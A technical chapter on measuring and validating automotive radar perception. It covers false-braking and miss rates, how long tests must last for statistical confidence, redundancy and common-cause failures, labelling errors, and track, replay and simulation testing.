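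In simulated dangerous scenes, braking to a standstill whenever the monitor raised an alarm cut one planner's collision rate from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent. About half the samples in those scenes were dangerous, so there was little opportunity for needless stops. On recordings of ordinary driving, the team counted an episode as a collision if the planned path came within a metre of another road user. The monitor caught between 34 and 54 per cent of these episodes, depending on the planner, with one false alarm every two minutes, and between 71 and 84 per cent with one every 30 seconds. Even the lower rate amounts to 30 false alarms an hour, compared with 3.6 at the middle threshold in the example.

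Requiring an alarm to persist can remove many false alarms. *LSRE* (2025) tested a different driving monitor on 30 minutes of uneventful driving in CARLA, and filtering over time reduced its false alarms from 8.29 to 0.98 per cent of frames. That is still about 18 seconds of false alarms in half an hour. A car at 50 km/h also travels about 7 metres for every half second the monitor waits. Xiong and colleagues regard one false alarm per hour as a rate relevant to deployment, but they could not measure it with only 50 minutes of test driving.

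## Measuring error rates and how much testing a claim needs

Fifty minutes of driving cannot establish a rate of one false alarm per hour, and emergency braking has to be far more reliable than that. The test length needed depends on which errors count, how rare they must be and how confident the developer wants to be in the result.

### From benchmark scores to events per hour

Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall over all confidence cutoffs, but it doesn't measure how often errors occur per unit of time or how long they last. Suppose two radar models each process 10,000 frames, about 17 minutes at ten frames a second, and each reports 100 false targets. The first model's false targets are scattered over the map and last one frame each. The second model's are all in the lane ahead and form a single ghost that lasts ten seconds. The two models could have the same AP, but only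 the second would make a car brake.

Benchmarks are also too short. K-Radar's official test set has 17,536 frames, which is 29 minutes at the same frame rate. If a model caused no false braking in that time, its true rate could still be six an hour, by a rule derived below.

A false-alarm probability per cell is precisely defined, but even a small one can produce many false alarms because each radar frame has so many cells. A grid of 256 range, 107 azimuth and 64 speed cells has about 1.75 million cells. If noise crosses the threshold in one cell out of a million, the radar produces an average of 1.75 false alarms per frame, or about 63,000 an hour at 10 frames per second.

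The step that groups neighbouring points removes nearly all of these. Suppose it accepts only groups of at least two adjacent cells. Each cell has 26 neighbours in three dimensions, so the grid contains about 23 million adjacent pairs. If noise affects each cell independently, the probability that both cells of a pair cross the threshold is one in a trillion, which leaves 0.8 false pairs an hour. If a tracker also requires a second pair near the same place in the next frame, false tracks occur less than once in a billion hours.

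The calculation wrongly treats errors as independent when it multiplies their probabilities. Sidelobes of one strong echo fill several neighbouring cells at once, and a bridge that looks like an obstacle in one frame usually looks like one in the next, which may help explain why Teslas have slowed down under bridges. To estimate false braking, engineers therefore have to count the situations that cause persistent errors, not individual cells.

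The braking decision also removes some of these errors. ISO/PAS 21448 (ISO, 2019), a specification for driver-assistance systems, models this decision with three conditions. The car brakes if the estimated probability that an object exists and the probability of hitting it are each high enough, and the time left before the collision is short enough. The table follows an invented example through the whole chain.

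| Stage | Share that passes | Left per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Car drives under a bridge or sign gantry | – | 10 |
| Radar reports a lasting obstacle on the road | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Camera fails to overrule the radar | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 |
| All braking conditions hold | 1 in 10 | 0.00001 |

The result is one false braking in 100,000 hours. Each share must apply to the cases that passed the previous stage. The camera might fail in one case out of 100 on average, but in one out of ten when the road under the bridge is dark. If the radar errors happen mostly at dark bridges, the true rate is then close to one in 10,000 hours.

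Correlation over time matters just as much for missed objects. Suppose a radar running at ten frames per second misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in every frame of a given second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres, would be one in ten billion. If a miss is followed by another miss 90 per cent of the time, that probability is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4 per cent, even though the miss rate per frame is the same.

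Debouncing, a filter that ignores rapid changes in a sensor's output, is the usual protection against brief false targets, but it makes late detection more likely. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety method behind BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one of their examples, debouncing causes most of the delay before braking, but they keep it because without it the car would brake falsely too often.

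### Errors that would change the driving decision

AP counts a false target behind a guard rail the same as one in the lane. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed counting errors by their effect on the car's decision instead. All three worked for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology. A safety-critical miss occurs when the perception system treats a dangerous situation as harmless, and a safety-critical ghost occurs when it treats a harmless situation as dangerous. "Ghost" here covers any false target with that effect, including one caused by noise or clutter.

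Small measurement errors can also be critical. In one of the paper's examples, a car travels at 30 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle 150 metres away. The car must brake at 3 metres per second squared from that moment if the vehicle is in its lane, but doesn't need to brake strongly if the vehicle is at the roadside. A position error of 5 metres, or 3.3 per cent of the distance, is enough to confuse a vehicle in the lane with one at the roadside.

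For errors that affect comfort more than safety, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count an error if the action the car chooses from its sensor data is worse than the best available action by more than a set margin $\epsilon$. They compare the actions using $Q(s,a)$, the value of action $a$ in the true situation $s$. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) turns a similar idea into a benchmark score. A planning network predicts the car's path twice, once from the labelled objects and once from the detected ones, and the score measures how much the two predictions differ.

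Another approach is to weight an error by the crash it would cause. Werling and colleagues calculate the collision speed from the initial speed $v_0$, the deceleration $a$ and the distance $d$ at which braking starts:

$$v_{\text{crash}} = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2ad}$$

At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop. If it starts braking 15 metres from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at 30 km/h. If it never detects the obstacle, it hits it at 60 km/h. An injury model then converts these speeds into probabilities of injury. A benchmark that measures only whether the radar eventually detected the obstacle would count the late detection as a success.

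The engineers then multiply this probability by how often the situation occurs to get a rate per hour. In the paper's illustrative example, another vehicle protrudes into the lane once in 50 hours, and the simulated probability of an injury at or above a chosen severity is 5.6 in 100,000. The product is about 1.1 such injuries per million hours, roughly ten times the budget for all situations combined. In the example, the engineers address this by limiting how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, without changing the sensors.

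As this example shows, a safety-critical error rate depends on the vehicle as well as the radar. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, Weast (2020) similarly argues about sensor accuracy in general that whether a sensing failure is relevant depends on the design of the whole system. A radar supplier therefore cannot quote one safety-critical miss rate for every car that uses its sensor, and a carmaker that raises the top speed changes the rate even if the radar stays the same.

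### How long a test must last

Suppose false brakings happen independently at a constant rate $\lambda$. The probability of driving for $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below some limit, the developer needs a test that a system at that limit would pass only 5 per cent of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

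To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car brakes falsely less than once in 100,000 hours, the developer must drive 300,000 hours without a single false braking. A hundred test cars driving 2,000 hours a year each would take a year and a half. ISO/PAS 21448 gives the general formula $T = -\ln(1-\alpha)/\lambda$, where $T$ is the driving time without a false braking, $\alpha$ is the confidence and $\lambda$ is the maximum rate to be shown. Driving for only 100,000 hours gives a confidence of 63 per cent.

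A system that barely meets the target will almost certainly fail this test. A system with a true rate of one in 300,000 hours, three times better than required, has only a 37 per cent chance of passing. At one in a million hours, the chance is 74 per cent.

If a false braking does occur, the test needs to be longer. With one event in $T$ hours, the limit is the rate at which one event or none would happen 5 per cent of the time:

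$$e^{-\lambda T}(1 + \lambda T) = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx \frac{4.74}{T}$$

| False brakings in the test | Upper limit on the rate (95%) | Hours needed to show less than one in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / T | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / T | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / T | 630,000 |

If the event comes after 50,000 hours, the developer can either keep it in the count and drive another 424,000 hours, or fix the fault, restart the count and drive 300,000. Keeping an early event in the count can therefore require more testing than restarting, as ISO warns. Restarting is legitimate only if the fix removed the cause. A team that changed nothing and restarted after every event would still complete an event-free run in 5 per cent of attempts with a system exactly at the limit, and would have a better than even chance of at least one such run in 14 attempts.

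The best estimate of a failure rate is lower than its upper limit, so readers of a safety claim need to know which one it reports. Werling and colleagues estimate the rate as $(n+1)/T$, where $n$ is the number of failures in $T$ hours. For 2,000 hours without a failure, this gives a rate of one failure per 2,000 hours. The 95 per cent upper limit is three times as high.

For fatal crashes, testing takes too many hours to be practical. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars are at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the fatality rate of human drivers at one per million hours and want automated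 cars to have a rate a thousand times lower. They estimate that showing this takes a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, but by the rule above, 95 per cent confidence would take three times as much. Werling and colleagues call this problem the "Approval Trap".

Radar error rates are easier to measure than death rates because errors are more frequent, but someone must then establish how many false brakings or misses are acceptable.

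### The ISO false-alarm example

Annex B of ISO/PAS 21448 shows one way to derive such a target, using an example AEB system that can brake at up to 0.9 g at speeds between 5 and 80 km/h. The hazard is braking for more than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no reason to. In that time, the car slows by about 3 km/h, given the example's limit on how fast the braking force builds up. A false detection that lasts for one or two radar frames is therefore unlikely to cause the hazard, but a bridge or a ghost detection beside a guard rail easily could.

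The specification then estimates how often such braking leads to a crash. Two cars follow each other at the same speed, and the front one brakes for no reason. A simulation draws the gap between them and the second driver's reaction time at random from known distributions, and records the share of cases $P_v$ that end in a collision at speed $v$. Traffic statistics supply the rest: the number of cars $N$, the distance $K$ that each travels in a year, and the number of rear-end collisions $A_v$ on roads with that speed limit. Leaving out an additional safety factor, the required distance per false braking is

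$$D_v = P_v\,\frac{N K}{A_v}$$

In an invented example, 40 million cars each drive 12,000 km a year and together have 48,000 rear-end collisions a year at a given speed limit, or one per 10 million km. If 5 per cent of false brakings cause a collision, the system is allowed one false braking per 500,000 km. At that rate, false braking would double the number of rear-end collisions unless the system prevented others. The safety factor can be set to require a longer distance between false brakings to allow for this.

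Driving 500,000 km without a false braking gives 63 per cent confidence that the rate is below the target of one per 500,000 km, and 95 per cent confidence takes 1.5 million km. The specification also suggests a mix of conditions, with 5 per cent of the distance in snow. In the longer drive that is 75,000 km, enough to rule out only rates above one false braking per 25,000 km. A system could therefore pass the whole test and still be twenty times worse than the target in snow. Because K-Radar's models behaved so differently in snow, a developer would want a separate target for it.

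The method also sets no limit on missed objects, which the driver is still expected to notice. The 2019 document mainly covered emergency braking and level 1 and 2 driver assistance.

ISO (2022) replaced it with a full standard, ISO 21448, which covers all levels of automation. Annex B now contains guidance on analysing scenarios and systems, and Annex C covers verification and validation, so the false-alarm example no longer has its own annex. The same reasoning still appears in the standard's definition of an acceptance criterion, where one example derives a tolerable rate of one accident per X km from traffic statistics. How to turn that rate into a test was still debated. In *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, a talk from the German Aerospace Center, Putze (2023) asked what the new standard requires or suggests for quantitative validation. (SOTIF, the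 safety of the intended functionality, concerns hazards from performance limits rather than broken parts.) Werling and colleagues complain that for level 3 and above the standard suggests dividing the vehicle's risk limit among its components but is vague about how.

Human crash statistics may also be too low a standard for a driverless car. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, accept them as a minimum but point out that they include drunk drivers and people who text while driving.

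### Multiplying reliabilities

Mobileye's way out of the long test is to build several perception systems that use different technology and test each one separately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues analyse three subsystems that each judge whether a situation is dangerous, with the majority deciding. The vote is wrong only if at least two subsystems make the same mistake. If each has a probability of at most $p$ of a safety-critical miss in an hour, and two of them fail together with a probability of at most $cp^2$, then adding up the three possible pairs gives at most $3cp^2$. The same holds for safety-critical ghosts, so the total is

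$$P_{\text{error}} \le 6cp^2$$

The factor $c$ equals 1 if the subsystems fail independently. With $p$ at one in 100,000 hours, the vote then fails at most 0.6 times in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 100,000 hours of data are enough to test each subsystem, instead of a billion for the complete system. For 95 per cent confidence, both figures triple, to 300,000 and three billion hours, so the proportional reduction is the same.

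A majority vote also causes less false braking than the simpler rule of braking whenever any of the three subsystems detects danger. That rule rarely misses a danger, but it brakes falsely about three times as often as a single subsystem would.

Voting requires a yes-or-no question, though. Three systems may propose three different paths, leaving no majority. Here Mobileye uses a primary system that proposes a path, a guardian that checks it, and a fallback whose path the car follows if the guardian rejects the primary system's path. The error probability again scales with $p^2$, under the same independence condition.

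BMW's engineers use the same principle. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a camera, a lidar and a radar vote on whether a pedestrian is ahead. In 1,000 encounters, the camera never misses the pedestrian, the lidar misses once and the radar misses twice. The team estimates each miss probability as $(n+1)/1002$, which gives about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000, and combines them into a failure probability of 1.1 in 100,000 for the vote. Testing the complete car to reach the same estimate would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many as the sensor test.

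### Common causes

These savings depend on $c$ being small. Suppose that each subsystem fails only in heavy spray, which occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and that it fails in one out of every 100 such hours. Averaged over all driving, each fails once in 100,000 hours, as the calculation requires. Suppose also that within the spray the failures are independent. Two given subsystems then fail together with a probability of

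$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

per hour, when full independence would give one in ten billion. So $c$ is 1,000, and the bound on the vote's error rises from 0.6 to 600 in a billion hours.

The correlation between the two subsystems is only about 1 per cent. For two failures with the same small probability $p$ and a correlation $\rho$, the factor is roughly

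$$c \approx 1 + \frac{\rho}{p}$$

A given correlation between subsystem failures matters more when each subsystem is more reliable. A correlation of 1 per cent makes the joint failure rate about a tenth higher than if failures were independent when each subsystem's miss probability is one in ten, and about a thousand times higher when it is one in 100,000.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect $c$ to be small because the sensors have different weaknesses. Radar works in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, while cameras are affected by bad weather but not by metal objects. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but they argue that the camera would miss objects while the lidar would report false ones from particles in the air. They add that the car would slow down in such conditions, which makes a needless stop less dangerous.

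The argument is convincing for radar and camera in fog, but weaker for lidar and camera, because both can miss the same pedestrian in fog. Smooth metal can produce reflections in both radar and lidar. The learned parts of the system add common causes of failure unrelated to sensor physics. For instance, if all three subsystems train on the same labels, each may treat a fallen crate as background.

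Measuring $c$ by ordinary driving, instead of arguing for its value, would take more testing than redundancy was supposed to avoid. To keep the total error rate below one in a billion hours, each pair of subsystems may fail together only about once in six billion hours. Confirming that degree of independence would take 18 billion hours of driving, six times as long as testing the complete system.

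Known common causes are much easier to handle. In the spray example, 300 hours of driving in heavy spray would contain about three failures of each subsystem, enough to make an engineer suspicious. Werling and colleagues recommend splitting the data by common cause and estimating the failure rates separately for each part. They also propose training the sensor channels on independent data sets. For causes that nobody has identified, engineers can use a beta factor, an assumed share of one channel's failures that also affect the other. ISO allows developers to reduce testing for independent elements if they account for dependence in this way. But Werling and colleagues note that the parameters of such models are hard to estimate because failures are rare. A beta factor of 1 per cent would give the same joint failure rate as the spray, and engineers could not distinguish it from zero with either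 300,000 hours per subsystem or 1,000 pedestrian encounters.

### Errors in the reference data

All these counts are accurate only if the reference labels are correct. If a city scene has 20 objects per frame, an hour of driving recorded at ten frames a second needs 720,000 object labels. If one label in 1,000 is missing, a perfect radar system appears to report 720 false targets an hour. The automatic labels that Chamseddine and colleagues used to train their ghost filter disagreed with manual ones 7 per cent of the time.

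People can correct many of these errors by checking where the radar and the labels disagree, but they will not find cases where both are wrong in the same way. If the radar and the lidar used for labelling both miss a dark, distant pedestrian, the miss is not counted, and the measured miss rate is too low.

False braking is easier to verify than missed objects. If a car brakes for no reason, even once in thousands of hours, the record shows when it braked, and a person can watch the video. If the car misses an object without hitting it, the record doesn't show when that happened.

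Some methods estimate the miss rate from how often sensors agree, without labels. Suppose that on the same drive a camera finds 900 pedestrians, a radar finds 800, and 720 appear in both lists, with no false targets in either. The radar found 720 of the camera's 900, so its recall is 80 per cent if the two fail independently. By the same logic, the camera's recall is 90 per cent. This implies that there were about 1,000 pedestrians and that both sensors missed about 20 of them. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. Berk's doctoral thesis *Safety Assessment of Environment Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles* (Technical University of Munich, 2019) develops statistical methods of this kind for car sensors.

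Such methods could draw on far more driving data than anyone can label. But if neither sensor could detect another 50 pedestrians, the three counts would be the same and the estimate would still be 20. A third sensor helps only if it can detect some of those 50. The method is therefore useful for measuring each sensor's ordinary error rate, but much less useful for proving that the sensors do not fail together.

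### When the count starts again

A test result applies to the version of the system that was tested. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of planning code means testing must start again, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. They consider perception easier to test, since the car's decisions have little effect on what its sensors record and engineers can run new software on old recordings. BMW's method also reuses recordings, so the team need not repeat its experiments for each software version.

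For radar, this works only if the recording was made before the step that changed. A developer who stored detection points can use them to test a new network, but not new firmware that selects the points differently. Storing everything is hardly possible, because at K-Radar's 260 megabytes per frame, the tensors from 300,000 hours of driving would fill 2.8 million terabytes.

Old recordings also become less useful with reuse. If engineers fix each failure they find and rerun the same test, the system gradually adapts to those recordings and the test undercounts the remaining errors. Werling and colleagues therefore recommend restricting developers' access to the validation data.

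A new operating area can change the error rate even if the software stays the same. If situation $i$ occurs $w_i$ times an hour and causes a false braking with probability $q_i$, the total rate is

$$\lambda = \sum_i w_i q_i$$

In the earlier example, the car drove under ten bridges or gantries an hour and braked falsely at one in a million, or once in 100,000 hours. In a city with 50 an hour, the same car would brake falsely once in 20,000 hours. A developer can calculate this in advance from the number of bridges and gantries per hour and the rate of false braking at them, but not from a total of 300,000 clean hours alone. The calculation assumes that the new city's bridges are like the old ones. If they are lower or made of steel, $q_i$ is different too, and the developer would have to drive there to measure the difference.

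BMW continues to collect evidence after release. For example, Werling and colleagues describe a team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal-risk stop in the customer fleet. If unexpected stops cluster in one region or on one stretch of road, BMW uses set criteria to decide when it must switch the system off there.

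## Track tests, replay and simulation

Developers who can't wait for rare situations to occur on the road have to stage them on a track, replay recordings of similar ones or simulate them. Each method leaves out part of the real situation, and a learned model may depend on the missing part.

### Soft targets on a track

On a test track, a robot steers the car towards a soft dummy of a vehicle or pedestrian, built to reflect radar about as strongly as the real thing. Testers can repeat an approach almost exactly, and satellite positioning gives the true distance to within a few centimetres. This makes the track the best place to measure when a radar first detects an object and how far off its estimate of the object's position is.

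Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, added "robustness layers" to its crash-avoidance tests in 2026. These vary the standard test, for instance with darkness, roadside clutter, or a target that moves at a different speed or heading. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues tested a production radar and camera under these variations. The camera detected far less at night. The radar's measurements barely changed, apart from a clear shift in sideways position when the target's heading varied and small distance errors in some other tests.

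For each measurement, the team kept only the detection closest to the target. The results therefore cover missed detections and position errors, but not ghost detections away from the target.

The team did not vary the type or appearance of the target. Developers train perception software on real road users, so nobody can guarantee that it will classify an altered dummy as one. Conversely, a network trained on track recordings may learn to recognise the standard dummy, and a good track result is then weak evidence that it will detect an overturned truck. For rain, fog and dirt, Euro NCAP relies mostly on data that manufacturers collect on public roads.

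### Rain chambers and electronic targets

A chamber with spray nozzles can produce heavy rain on demand, but only over a short distance. The British measurements imply a loss of 45 dB per kilometre in a cloudburst, so the echo from an object 30 metres away in a chamber would lose 2.7 dB, compared with 9 dB for an echo from 100 metres on the road. Fog is even harder to test usefully. The densest fog would weaken the echo by less than half a decibel in the same chamber, so almost any radar would pass.

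Rain chambers are much better for testing water on the sensor cover, since the signal loss it causes is the same at every distance. However, the chamber walls produce reflections that an open road doesn't have, so a network may fail because of the walls rather than the rain.

An electronic target simulator takes the place of a physical object by receiving the radar's chirp, delaying it, shifting its frequency and sending it back at a chosen strength. A delay of 0.4 microseconds imitates an object 60 metres away, and a shift of about 10 kHz imitates a closing speed of 20 metres per second at 77 GHz. Kang and colleagues used such a device to imitate a large vehicle behind their muddy plate. The bench is also a good place to test interference, because engineers can transmit a second radar's chirps with precise timing.

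A typical radar target simulator returns one clean echo for each simulated object, which is enough to test range, speed and the detection threshold. A real car nearby returns many echoes from its bumper, wheels and underside. Testing a network that recognises cars by the pattern of their radar points therefore requires several simulated echoes that move together correctly. Otherwise, the network may not recognise the target as a car.

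### Replay and its limit

Replay feeds recorded radar signals through new software. The echoes are real, including multipath and clutter that nobody knew how to model, and engineers can compare two versions of a network on the same drive. As with BMW's recordings, the stored data must come from before the processing step that changed. Replay also can't show what a different chirp or antenna would have received. For example, if a new radar changes frequency when it detects interference, an old recording still contains the interference at the old frequency.

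A larger problem is that the recording doesn't change when the new software would have driven differently. Suppose the recorded car approached an obstacle at 20 metres per second without braking, and the new software brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car should be travelling at 14 metres per second after one second and 8 metres per second after two, putting it 3 metres and then 12 metres further back than in the recording. The recording still shows the obstacle approaching at 20 metres per second, as if the brakes had failed, so the software may brake harder.

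Replaying a recorded drive can show whether the software would have started to brake, but not what would have happened next. Braking would have changed the radar's position, and with it the fades caused by the road surface and the ghosts caused by walls, so correcting the distances in the recording would not be enough. Other drivers would also have reacted. *RadarGen* supports editing a recorded scene and generating new radar points for it, which could extend a replay past the start of braking, but the new points would be a model's estimates rather than measurements.

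### How radar simulators work

A simulation can continue after the car brakes, because it calculates new radar data for each new position. *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (Ngo, Bauer and Resch, 2021) compared three common kinds of simulator. The simplest is an ideal model, which detects every object in the field of view and spreads points around its outline without error.

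A data-driven or statistical model uses recordings to learn where points usually appear on a car seen from a given angle, and how many appear at a given distance. It then draws random points from those distributions. This is fast and needs no description of the car's materials, but a model fitted only to recordings from dry roads has no basis for simulating a wet one.

A ray-tracing model sends out rays and calculates the power that returns from each surface they hit:

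$$P_r = \frac{P_t\,G^2\lambda^2\sigma}{(4\pi)^3 r^4}$$

Here $P_t$ is the transmitted power, $G$ the antenna gain in that direction, $\lambda$ the wavelength, $\sigma$ the radar cross-section and $r$ the distance. The model compares the received power with the noise and keeps the echoes that cross a threshold. Ngo and colleagues used the simple version, in which each ray returns from the first surface it hits. To produce ghosts, the model has to follow rays beyond that first surface. If every hit sends out ten more rays, following them for two further bounces takes about a hundred times as much computation.

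A physical simulator that produces a full radar tensor must also imitate the sensor's signal processing, which suppliers often keep secret. *RadSimReal* (Bialer and Haitman, 2024) avoids imitating it by using a point spread function, the blurred pattern that one small reflector produces in the radar's output. According to *Controllable Radar Simulation with Waveform Parameter Embedding*, users can extract this pattern from a simple set of measurements, then add a copy at every reflection point in the scene. The pattern includes the radar's sidelobes, but a ghost appears only if the scene model includes a reflection point for it.

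Hamilton and Heckman complain that simulated radar is in practice lidar geometry with added noise, so it leaves out multipath and the effects of rain and snow. Simulators omit other effects for practical reasons. Simulating a wet surface requires knowing how it reflects at 77 GHz. Simulating interference requires a model of the other cars' radars and their timing, and simulating ageing requires measurements from old sensors, which a new product does not yet have.

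### Measuring the gap

Ngo and colleagues, from Bosch and the University of Stuttgart, drove cars on a proving ground and recorded their exact positions. They then reproduced the drives in simulation and compared the real and simulated radar points, then the outputs of a tracker that received those points. One measure of the points resembles the Chamfer distance from the RaDelft experiments, but it includes differences in speed as well as position and uses the larger of the two directional distances instead of their sum.

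The table shows some of the results from a drive in which one car followed a figure of eight in front of a stationary radar. All values lie between 0 and 1.

| Measure | Ideal | Data-driven | Ray tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between point clouds (lower is better) | 0.381 | 0.051 | 0.152 |
| Error in number of points (lower is better) | 0.435 | 0.304 | 0.064 |
| Difference in measured speeds (lower is better) | 0.409 | 0.040 | 0.161 |
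| Overlap of tracked boxes (higher is better) | 0.545 | 0.347 | 0.346 |

The ideal model had the least realistic points but produced the most realistic boxes. The team had tuned the tracker on real data, so its boxes from the real radar were close to the car's true position, and the ideal model's error-free points produced nearly the same boxes. A developer who compared only the boxes would have chosen the simulator with the least realistic radar data.

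Ray tracing had the smallest overall gap in almost all the drives, but the data-driven model was closest when several cars crossed in front of the radar. Gaps were larger with several vehicles than with one, probably because the models left out multipath.

### Whether the ranking carries over

Some detectors trained only on simulated data work well on real data. Weston, Parker Jones and Posner (2020), in *There and Back Again*, trained a simulator to turn elevation maps into radar images. A network trained only on these images came within four percentage points of the same network trained on real data. Bialer and Haitman, from General Motors, report comparable performance for a detector trained only on their simulation.

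These results show that simulation can be good enough for training. Testing requires a more complete simulator, because failures caused by an effect won't appear if the simulator leaves that effect out. Suppose detector A finds 95 per cent of cars in simulation, while detector B deletes suspected reflections and finds 92 per cent. If the simulator doesn't model multipath reflections, A looks better. In a real tunnel, a car using A may brake for ghost objects that B would have removed, so B may be the better detector there.

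To test whether detectors rank the same in simulation as in real drives, a team would have to run several detectors on paired real and simulated drives and compare the rankings separately for missed objects and false targets. The paired drives from Ngo and colleagues suit this test, but their study used only one tracker.

### Listing disturbances by physical cause

Even an accurate simulator tests only the situations someone gives it. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) argues that no amount of fleet driving can guarantee coverage of every relevant factor. The association instead starts from how each sensor works and identifies what could disturb it.

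This approach is also the basis of an international standard, ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), which describes scenario-based safety evaluation for limited-access highways. Japan formulated the standard, according to its economy ministry's announcement, *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (METI, 2022). The industry framework first appeared in 2020 and now also covers ordinary roads, cyclists and pedestrians.

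For radar, the framework uses a matrix whose rows list causes of perception errors in the car and its sensor, the surroundings and the object itself. The columns list the effects on the signal, such as a weaker echo from the object, added noise or unwanted echoes. The matrix marks 118 causes that can lead to a missed object and 66 that can lead to a false one. A tunnel, a noise barrier and an even film of water on the sensor can each have a large impact, heavy rain and other cars' radars a medium one, and fog a small one.

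Causes in the same column count as interchangeable, so a tester can choose whichever is easiest to reproduce, provided its range covers the operational design domain. This works for a classical threshold, which responds only to an echo's strength relative to its surroundings, but it is less safe for a neural network. Dirt and wet snow may weaken an echo equally, but the snow may also add its own echoes, and the K-Radar models that had never trained on snow failed in it. For a learned model, the tester should check that two causes have the same effect before substituting one for the other.

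The framework describes five radar disturbances in detail, all of which involve missed objects. For example, a truck masks a motorcycle, a roadside pole masks a pedestrian, and a metal sign beyond the crest of a hill masks a stopped car. The matrix also lists ghosts from walls, water on the sensor and interference from another car's radar, but none of the five detailed disturbances covers these.

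The association checked its traffic scenarios against Japanese crash records and found that they covered 99.89 per cent of the vehicle-to-vehicle accident scenes. About 10 per cent of German motorway accidents fell outside the scenarios, in categories that include obstacles and animals on the road. Both checks concern how road users move, so they do not test whether the list of radar disturbances is complete. The association notes that public driving data often lack the causes of perception errors.

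### A stopped car by a tunnel wall

Suppose a team wants to test whether a car detects a stationary vehicle near a tunnel wall in rain. The table gives invented values for this test, though the angles and the three echo sizes follow the Japanese framework.

| Parameter | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of approaching car | 50 to 100 km/h in steps of 10 | 6 |
| Gap between stopped car and wall | 0.5, 1, 2, 3 m | 4 |
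| Angle of stopped car | 0, 10, 30 degrees | 3 |
| Radar cross-section | small, medium, large | 3 |
| Wall surface | concrete, tiles, metal panels | 3 |
| Bend | straight and three radii | 4 |
| Position of stopped car | outside, at the entrance, 20 m inside, 100 m inside | 4 |
| Rain outside | 5, 25, 50, 100 mm/h | 4 |
| Loss from water on sensor, each way | 0, 3, 6, 10 dB | 4 |
| Other radars in view | 0, 1, 5 | 3 |

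The table has no row for the distance to the stopped car, because each approach covers all distances. Multiplying the numbers in the last column together gives 497,664 combinations. If each took ten minutes to test on a track, testing them all would take nine and a half years of continuous driving. If a simulated approach has 100 radar frames and each takes one second to compute, a thousand processors would finish in about 14 hours. Adding five more parameters with four values each would multiply the computing time by 1,024, to more than a year and a half.

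Pairwise testing reduces the number of runs by requiring only that every pair of values occurs together in at least one run. There are 646 such pairs here, and each run covers 45 of them. Since speed has six values and the next-largest parameters have four each, the minimum is 24 runs. Pairwise testing can miss a failure that occurs only when tiles, a 30-degree angle and a wet sensor are combined. Covering every set of three values takes at least 96 runs.

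Random sampling makes no assumption about how many values must combine. If 3,000 random runs produce no failure, the team can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one combination in 1,000 fails. This is not yet a failure rate on the road, because the runs include cloudbursts as often as light rain. To convert it, the team weights each run by how much more or less common its conditions are in traffic:

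$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $I_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the probability of the run's conditions in traffic, and $q$ is their probability in the test. If cloudbursts make up a quarter of the runs but only one in 1,000 real encounters, a failure in a cloudburst counts as 0.004 of a failure. The estimate requires $p$, which is hard to know for conditions such as water on the sensor.

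A third strategy is to concentrate runs near the boundary between passing and failing. A radar with a resolution of one degree can separate the car's side from the wall by angle only if the gap between them spans at least one degree. With the wet-road braking from earlier, the approaching car needs 73 metres to stop from 80 km/h, and one degree at that distance is 1.3 metres. The critical gap is about half a metre at 50 km/h and 1.9 metres at 100 km/h. Most runs should therefore use gaps near these values, but some should use other gaps in case there are failures the calculation doesn't cover, such as the network mistaking a car well clear of the wall for a maintenance niche.

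Some combinations are also redundant. For example, a car 100 metres inside a tunnel is out of the rain, although its sensor may still be wet. Annexes to the ISO standard cover parameter variation and constrained-random testing, which draws random cases within set rules.

### What makes a simulation credible

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association recommends validating a simulator first without disturbances, using a metal reflector of known strength, and then with disturbances. If the simulated and real results differ only in the second step, the model of the disturbance is probably wrong. The simulator must also reproduce the failure. In one test, a truck and a motorcycle approach side by side, and the motorcycle's simulated echo has to disappear in the truck's under the same conditions as on a real track.

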